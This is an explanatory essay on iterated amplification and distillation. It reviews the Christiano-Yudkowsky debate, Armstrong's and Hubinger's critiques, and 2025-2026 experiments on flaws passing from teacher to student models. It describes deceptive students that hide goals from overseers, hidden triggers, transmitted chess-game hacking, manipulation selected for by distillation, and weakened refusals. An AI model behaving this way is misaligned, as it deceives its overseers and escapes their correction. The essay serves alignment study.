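In a later comment on Zhu's FAQ, Yudkowsky guessed that the dispute depended on two questions. The first was how cleanly a network can be taught what its trainers intend by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's parameters step by step to reduce its error. The second was whether corrigibility has a simple core that training can find.

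Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever the network learns, so that some ordinary-looking inputs would make it behave in ways its trainers never intended, as adversarial examples do with image classifiers. He didn't think any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. A system that searches hard for effective plans is more likely to encounter such inputs because it generates unusual inputs for itself. He also didn't think IDA could start with something weak and harmless. He argued that a person with an IQ of 100 won't build an aligned person with an IQ of 140, even in a thousand years, so the first corrigible model would already have to be very smart, with only gradient descent to align it.

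Christiano answered that he wanted a model that never fails irrecoverably, not one that matches a complicated target exactly, and that the model could keep "an extremely wide safety margin" around such failures. If the model makes ordinary mistakes on new inputs, developers can train it on those inputs. The difficult case is a mistake that disables the means of correcting mistakes. One reader doubted that anyone could separate such catastrophes from ordinary mistakes in a system entrusted with, say, preventing nuclear war, where many small decisions might go wrong together. Christiano replied that he was trying to avoid failures of alignment, and conceded that his method wouldn't find the best possible policy.

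Yudkowsky accepted that corrigibility is probably simpler than human values as a whole, but he considered deference an "anti-natural" shape for a mind and compared it to believing that 51 is prime. A superintelligence could in principle hold that belief consistently, refusing to learn that 51 is 3 × 17 while reasoning well about everything else. But training on examples of what people think such a mind would do is very unlikely to produce one, because almost everything else the mind learns pushes against the belief. He expected deference to come under the same pressure as a model became smarter and reflected on its own goals.

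Christiano asked how much larger a model would have to be to do its task well and also behave corrigibly on every input. He said his plan didn't rely on corrigibility learned in one situation carrying over to another. He compared alignment to a cryptography library, which takes a lot of work to get right but can then run with larger security parameters as computers get faster. He put the chance that alignment scales like this at more than one in three, and thought Yudkowsky was more than 90% confident that it doesn't. His best guess was that half of their disagreement was about amplification and half was about whether anything like gradient descent can provide a worst-case guarantee. The second half concerns distillation, and nobody had yet developed a working method for providing such a guarantee.

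### Aligned only for lack of power

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had no real objection to the distillation step itself. He thought it could introduce small errors, but that its success was mostly an empirical matter. Armstrong's *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018) is about the property that the step is supposed to preserve. A spam filter is aligned as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages. Give it that power and it may do harm with exactly the same goal. Armstrong therefore defines alignment relative to a set of tasks T[n] and a set of available policies P[n], and distinguishes two claims about the successor of an aligned model A[n]:

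- The successor A[n+1] remains aligned when it does only the old tasks T[n] and chooses only among the old policies P[n].
- The successor remains aligned when it takes on its own wider tasks T[n+1] and can choose from its own larger set of policies P[n+1].

He thought some process could probably achieve the weaker guarantee, which covers only old tasks and powers. IDA needs the guarantee to cover new ones, because each round is meant to produce a model that can do more.

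In an earlier post, *ALBA*, Armstrong showed how the induction could fail without any error in copying. Suppose a reward function matches human happiness in ordinary circumstances and every agent passes it on unchanged. Eventually one agent is powerful enough to push the world into extraordinary circumstances, where it maximises the same reward with disastrous results, and its overseer approves because it has the same objective.

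Armstrong also described how distillation could create manipulation where none existed. Suppose H runs several copies of the model on a problem, each with a different random seed, and stops them all as soon as one offers a plan H likes. Distilling this process favours whatever produces acceptable plans fastest, so after a few rounds the students may be very good at manipulating H. Tests of alignment can have the same effect, because they select for students that look uncorrupted.

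Christiano responded by confirming to Armstrong that he defined an aligned agent as one that takes no unaligned actions and also assesses a more capable successor in a way that preserves alignment, including the disposition to pass it on. Armstrong agreed that the induction works with this definition but found it much less intuitive, because H must then secure a property in A[0] that will hold for every later model. He suspected that any such property would fail somewhere, be too narrow, or already contain a full account of human values, which would make the induction unnecessary. The definition makes the argument valid but does not show that any real model satisfies it. Christiano proposed corrigibility as the property, because a corrigible agent in unfamiliar circumstances would ask its users what they want rather than maximise its old reward.

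### Hubinger and relaxed adversarial training

Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, treats distillation as a problem of inner alignment in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Outer alignment is whether people would like a model that really pursued its training objective. Inner alignment is whether training produces such a model, rather than one with a different goal that scores equally well. With unlimited data and training, the imitation form of IDA would lead to the equivalent of an enormous tree of people consulting one another, which Hubinger thinks could be safe if the people are suitable. Real training is finite, and might produce a deceptive model that imitates its overseer well only to keep training from changing its goal.

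Periodic inspections by the amplified system may not catch a deceptive student, even though the amplified system is at least as strong as any system the student has learned to imitate. The student has to compress what that system does, and if it compresses well enough, it could become the stronger of the two. A weaker student could also escape detection if deception is easier to hide than to find. If the student becomes deceptive between inspections, it may already be disguising its reasoning by the next one.

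Hubinger's remedy is to train the student to imitate the overseer and, at the same time, to lower the probability of catastrophe as the overseer estimates it. This is meant to steer training away from deception from the start. He had developed the method at OpenAI with Christiano as his mentor, and described it in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019).

The method is "relaxed" because the adversary doesn't have to produce an actual input that makes the student fail. A deceptive student might behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. No adversary could write that input, but it could describe it as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". For each description α, the overseer estimates how likely such an input is and what the student would do with it, and the largest product serves as the student's penalty:

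P(unacceptable) ≈ max over α of [P(α in deployment) × P(unacceptable behaviour given α)]

Hubinger also calculated how little assurance a clean training record gives. If the student behaved acceptably in all m training steps, every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, and deployment is statistically identical to training, then the chance of at least one unacceptable action in n deployment steps is n/(m + n + 1). That is about half if deployment lasts as long as training. The risk is higher with a deceptive student that can tell deployment from training, because the assumption that the two are identical no longer holds.

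In relaxed adversarial training, the overseer contains copies of the student, so a deceptive student may be judging itself. Hubinger suggests keeping people involved, at least early on, and using an older, trusted copy of the student for oversight. If that copy finds a fault, developers can search back through saved versions for the point where the fault first appeared and retrain from the version just before it.

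A reader of Yudkowsky's FAQ comment had raised the related problem that the overseer might perform well on average but still fail on the one student it currently has to check. Christiano answered that about half of the overseer's training tasks would be repeated checks of the current student. An overseer that fails 10% of the time would then fail 10% of those checks, which is much better than a student that behaves catastrophically on 10% of its inputs. His argument assumes that the failures are scattered across the checks, rather than caused by a single blind spot that defeats all of them.

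Hubinger added that a student might learn to pass the overseer's check without becoming safe, and that this would make its reasoning harder to read. He hoped the overseer could check something simpler than the absence of deception, such as myopia. A myopic student chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what the overseer would say, without considering the consequences. He was more worried about the approval form of distillation, because it directly rewards the student for fooling H. But he thought it might also produce a more capable overseer.

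Jessica Taylor, formerly of MIRI, doubted that theory could settle such questions. In *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* (2017), she wrote that ALBA rests on plausibility arguments, and that analysing informed oversight formally would require a model of humans as reasoners with limited computation, which nobody had. Christiano hoped instead for an argument from plausible empirical assumptions, with very good evidence for each.

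### The cruxes

Yudkowsky would have taken a practical interest in the proposal if, among other things, imperfect copies robustly kept the goodness of the people they imitate. This is the first crux on his list, and it covers two kinds of copy: D-imitations, which have a permitted degree of imperfection D, and DD-imitations, which imitate a system built from D-imitations. Researchers could test this by distilling the same overseer into students of varying quality and examining their errors. Christiano's view would gain support if worse students just gave more wrong or useless answers. Yudkowsky's would gain support if students that match the overseer closely on average still competently pursued something else on rare inputs, and better training didn't eliminate this behaviour.

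Christiano's approach also depends on a slightly stronger overseer being able to detect what a student hides. Researchers could test this by giving a student a concealed goal and checking whether an overseer can find it without being told what it is. If the overseer could do this reliably with modest resources, and still could as both models became more capable, that would be strong evidence for his approach. If the overseer had to be far stronger than the student, or if training against its judgments mainly taught students to hide better, that would be evidence against it.

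The remaining disagreement is over whether small errors in corrigibility shrink or grow over repeated rounds. Researchers could start the loop with a slightly flawed student and measure the flaw after each distillation. Christiano claims that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, which would be supported if the flaw shrank and undermined if it grew. But a commenter in the FAQ discussion suspected that the only broad basin contains students that seem corrigible until they get a chance to act otherwise. Christiano replied that a student waiting for such a chance is outside the basin, and that small errors wouldn't gradually turn a corrigible student into one. A shrinking flaw therefore supports him only if the overseer can also recognise a student that is waiting for its chance.

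## Later experiments on distillation and the proposal's standing in 2026

Richard Möhn ran an early experiment on how a faulty overseer affects the loop. Christiano funded the project, and William Saunders helped to get the 2018 code running again. Möhn made the overseer fail some of the time and trained a tiny model on easy tasks. The student became more reliable than the overseer, which makes sense if the errors are scattered. If an overseer is right nine times out of ten and otherwise gives a random wrong answer, the right answer is still the most common one, so a student that always picks the most likely answer will beat its teacher. But if the overseer makes the same error every time, the student can't tell from the training data that it is an error. Möhn's other results either confirmed what he expected or were spoiled by mistakes he acknowledged. He left alignment research in 2020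 without publishing results for the reinforcement learning version he had planned.

Nobody seems to have tested distillation with the overseer Christiano had in mind, a person who directs copies of the model and has informed oversight of the student. In the experiments of 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly gave a model a known flaw, used it to teach another model, and measured how much of the flaw the second model picked up. The teacher was a single finished model, and nobody inspected the student's reasoning during training. These experiments therefore tested what a training signal can transmit, but not whether an amplified overseer would catch it.

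### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the numbers, and the copy came to prefer owls too, an effect they called subliminal learning. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues report in *Beyond Owls* (2026) that the preference passed between models built on the same pretrained network, but not from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to Alibaba's open model Qwen. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Distillation moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, and models with similar parameters may share behaviours that the training text never expresses.

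IDA's design comes close to meeting this condition. In the single-model version, the overseer's helpers are copies of the student, so they share its pretrained network.

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether traits more complex than a preference for owls could pass this way. They fine-tuned a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then had it write number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. A student trained on the numbers answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name, and never when the name was male. In another test, they altered a teacher's internal activations so that it always tried to hack a chess game it could win only by cheating. Students trained on that teacher's numbers tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

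The French experiment is the more worrying one for Christiano's argument because the student acquired a trigger as well as a behaviour. Yudkowsky expected imperfect copies to misbehave on rare inputs, but this student did so because its teacher did. An overseer checking the training answers would have seen only lists of numbers.

Skills were harder to transmit. The same researchers taught a model to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network, then trained students on the model's word lists and answers to general questions, after removing digits and anything related to the task. The teacher explained 92% of the variation in the network's outputs. A student that learned only from the teacher's chosen words picked up the answer format but explained none of the variation. One that learned to match the teacher's probabilities for its 32 likeliest next tokens (words or pieces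 of words) explained 38%, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula. A person overseeing a student provides no such probabilities, which limits how much skill can be transmitted but doesn't prevent it. Ordinary text unrelated to counting raised another student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%.

The effect can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to the training method. LoRA keeps a model's original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. The correction's "rank" limits how complex it can be. In their experiments with preferences for animals, transmission was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. At one rank, a student taught by a teacher that preferred wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system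 prompt matched the one used in training. With no system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% for an untrained model.

Their title overstates their finding, since they studied simple preferences in fairly small models. But Dubiński and colleagues also used LoRA, so their results don't refute the title's claim. A developer running IDA might well train all the weights, and there is little evidence that subliminal learning would still occur in that case.

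### Teachers that only give scores

Christiano meant most of the alignment to come from approval training. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested something close to this. They fine-tuned a model to give harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice, and used it to teach a copy of the original, well-behaved model on harmless prompts. In what they call on-policy distillation, the student A writes an answer x token by token, and the teacher T reports only how likely it would have been to write each token. Training minimises the average over the student's answers of

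Σᵢ [log A(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) − log T(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)]

The student is never given any text that the teacher wrote. The table shows the share of answers that were harmful but coherent when the student was an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. The teachers averaged 83%, and the original model scored 7%.

| Training method | Who writes the answers | What the teacher supplies | After broad harmless prompts | After maths problems |
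|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Teacher | The text | 58% | 26% |
| Off-policy distillation | Teacher | Probabilities for every possible next token | 72% | about 30% |
| On-policy distillation | Student | The probability of each token the student chose | 67% | 25% |

Training on the teacher's scores alone therefore passed on more of the flaw than training on its text did. The student ended up just as misaligned when the researchers used another model to discard its harmful answers before each update. In one variant, the student trained on the reference solutions to the maths problems, with the bad teacher supplying only probabilities, and still gave harmful answers 22% of the time.

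On-policy distillation is imitation on examples the student generates. It isn't quite approval training, because the teacher's score measures how closely an answer resembles its own, not the answer's quality. A single considered rating of a whole answer would give the student far less information about the overseer. But Christiano's plan still requires an aligned overseer, and these results show why, since a misaligned one can misalign a student even when every answer in the training set looks fine.

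A teacher can sometimes pass an attitude to a student that doesn't share its pretrained network. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained one version of a Qwen model to be willing to risk harm to people for the sake of an operational goal, and another to be inclined to avoid it. They then trained students from other model families or an older Qwen generation on one teacher's answers to ordinary science and reasoning questions, using only questions that both teachers had answered correctly. In tests that set an operational goal against human safety, IBM's Granite model avoided harm 51.5% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 28.1% after learning from the other. For the older Qwen model, the figures were 58.7% and 31.0%. The difference was smaller when the teachers only scored the students' own answers.

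About 2% of the tokens carried a large part of the signal. At these tokens, the two teachers would have chosen different words, often ordinary ones such as "how" or "rather". Leaving them out of training reduced the gap by 59% for Granite and 29% for Qwen. Having another model paraphrase the answers didn't eliminate the gap. In IDA, H combines and rewrites the replies of many copies, which might dilute such traces, but the paraphrasing result is a reason not to count on that. Teachers built from a Mistral model passed on much less, however, and no teacher consistently affected whether students refused harmful requests.

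### Whether a flaw shrinks from round to round

Christiano's basin argument predicts that small flaws diminish as the loop repeats. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a flaw survives one round. They weakened a teacher's tendency to refuse harmful requests by altering its internal activations, had it answer 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained a student on the answers. The transfer ratio compares the rise in the student's compliance with the rise in the teacher's. In the worst case for Qwen, the altered teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests and its student with 60%, compared with 4% for the unaltered teacher and 6% for that teacher's student:

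τ = (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) ≈ 0.61

With an older Llama model, by contrast, the student's compliance rate stayed at 5% even when the teacher complied with 45% of requests. It rose to 25% only when the teacher's rate reached 94%.

König and colleagues ran one round and left open whether the effect accumulates. If each student went on to teach the next and the ratio stayed at 0.61, only about 8% of the original flaw would remain after five rounds. But every student in this experiment started as a fresh copy of the well-behaved model, which presumably limited how much of the flaw it acquired. A single model that trains continuously wouldn't have this protection, because it starts each round as the previous, flawed student.

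It seems easier for a good teacher to correct a bad student than for a bad teacher to corrupt a good one. Askin and colleagues had a well-behaved teacher retrain students that had received narrow harmful training, using broad harmless prompts. All three methods brought the students close to their original behaviour, whereas bad teachers had only partly corrupted good students. In a related test, good examples from almost any single subject and type of task repaired the damage nearly everywhere. These results are consistent with a basin of attraction, although the researchers suspect that the models' extensive earlier safety training explains them. Tang and Yen had less success with further training on pairs of better and worse answers. Both groups of students became more cautious, but those taught by the harm-accepting teacher remained less cautious than those taught by an ordinary one.

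None of these students was trying to resist correction. Christiano's critics worried about a student that hides its aims until it has a chance to act on them, and the same training might teach such a student to hide them better.

### Abilities that a teacher has learned to hide

A student may also fail to inherit an ability its teacher still has. Developers sometimes try to remove a dangerous ability from a finished model, a process called unlearning. Usually the model only stops displaying the ability, and a little further training brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained small models on English and Korean, suppressed the Korean, and then distilled each suppressed model into a network with random weights. The new network learned English, but when the researchers tried to teach it Korean, it learned much more slowly than its teacher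 relearned it, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen any Korean. They found the same pattern when they suppressed multiplication and division.

Another test showed that a student's starting weights matter. Two students were trained to match a model that had never seen Korean, one starting from random weights and the other from a model that already knew Korean. Both ended up matching almost perfectly, but the second relearned Korean quickly with further training. So two models can agree on nearly every output and still differ greatly in what a little more training will bring out. This supports the worry behind Hubinger's work on inner alignment, that good behaviour in training reveals little about what else a model could do.

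Training from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation:

θ_start = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

Here θ is the model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the scale of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model to erase. Damaging the model more made the removal last longer, but the model also took longer to repair. At the strongest settings, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% as much computation. In a more realistic test, which targeted weapons-related knowledge in a 2-billion-parameter model, the removal lasted longer than with unlearning alone, but the model scored 4.88% lower on a general knowledge test. The researchers attribute the lower score to repairing the model on too little data.

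For IDA, this is a reason to train a series of separate students from scratch rather than train one model continuously. A fresh student can't inherit leftover structure through its weights. But it still learns whatever the teacher's outputs carry, and Tang and Yen found that a disposition can pass between model families through those outputs. An ability that a teacher never uses on the training data is also easier to leave behind than a goal that influences many of its answers.

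### Refusals in distilled reasoning models

Developers now routinely distil large reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, into smaller ones. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they came from. A set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers failed 80% of the time on the original assistants and 20% of the time on the distilled versions.

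Models fine-tuned on written reasoning in that study also refused 83% of simple, harmless questions about right and wrong, up from 0.5%, and their toxicity scores more than doubled, from 18% to 42%. Christiano was prepared to accept failures like refusing a harmless question, which is useless but not malign, but he was not prepared to accept helping with a harmful request.

The size of the loss depends on the test. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), models distilled from the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 were about 2% less accurate than their base models at identifying risky content, but gave somewhat fewer harmful responses. Distillation can weaken refusals even when it doesn't teach reasoning or use dangerous material. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training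 on harmless instructions made student models in several model families more willing to comply with harmful requests, and that the format of the training prompts made this worse.

Most of these students had no safety examples to learn from, so it isn't surprising that they lost some of their caution. Christiano's overseer, by contrast, would judge harmful requests along with everything else. But adding refusals to the training data doesn't always prevent this loss. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes students that learned from a teacher's refusals and became easier to trick into harmful answers. When the researchers used only simple refusals, the success rate of such attacks fell by 1.7 percentage points for a Qwen model and 6.7 for a Llama model, but still rose by 7.0 for Google's Gemma. All three also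 got worse at school mathematics.

Refusals learned through distillation may also be shallow. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and found that, on some prompts, the first sentence of the model's reasoning settled whether it would refuse, and openings with similar meanings consistently led to opposite outcomes. In an OpenAI model used for comparison, the decision developed gradually. The researchers suggest that a student imitating written reasoning may learn the form of deliberation without its full function. If they are right, an overseer who reads a distilled student's reasoning could judge it too favorably.

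### Where the proposal stands

After the 2018 experiment, OpenAI worked on parts of the idea. In 2021, its researchers trained a language model to summarise whole books by summarising passages and then summarising the summaries, with people judging the individual summaries. In 2023, in work on weak-to-strong generalisation, its researchers showed that GPT-4 could outperform a much weaker model on many language tasks after being fine-tuned on that model's labels. Neither project implemented the full loop, and no laboratory appears to have published results from running it on language models.

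Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. That year he, Cotra and Xu set out the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is largely informed oversight without the loop of amplification and distillation. They considered having AI systems help people understand as much as the model does, which is roughly what amplification is for. But they objected that gradient descent might find useful ways of predicting the world faster than human science could, even with AI assistance. The overseer would then know less than the student, and the oversight lemma would fail. So his research moved to the difficulty of keeping the overseer as well informed as the student, which had made distillation hard to trust. Any method that trains on an overseer's judgment needs such an overseer, with or without amplification.

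Some current training loosely resembles IDA. A model reasons at length about a problem, and developers then train it, or a smaller model, on the results. The two approaches differ in how developers choose which results to reinforce. As Kini and colleagues describe it, reinforcement learning for reasoning typically rewards correct answers or the approval of an automatic verifier. Such checks are often available in mathematics and programming, and they stop errors from feeding into the next round. IDA is meant for tasks that have no such check. The success of reasoning models therefore shows that a fast model can learn much of what a slow process works out, but it doesn't show that the process remains reliable when its answers can't be checked.

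*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) cites iterated amplification as a forerunner and also uses a chain of overseers. In this scheme, called nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. The researchers treat each step as a contest and rate the two sides on the Elo scale from chess, on which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. In their numerical examples, the chain succeeded less than 52% of the time when the final system was 400 points stronger than the first overseer, and less often for larger gaps.

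They also calculated the best number of steps. Adding steps makes oversight easier at each one but creates more chances to fail, a tradeoff Christiano also had to weigh. These figures concern whether an overseer can win against a stronger system, and each system that passes becomes the next overseer. The calculation leaves out the distillation problem, which is how to train a system that is fit for that role.
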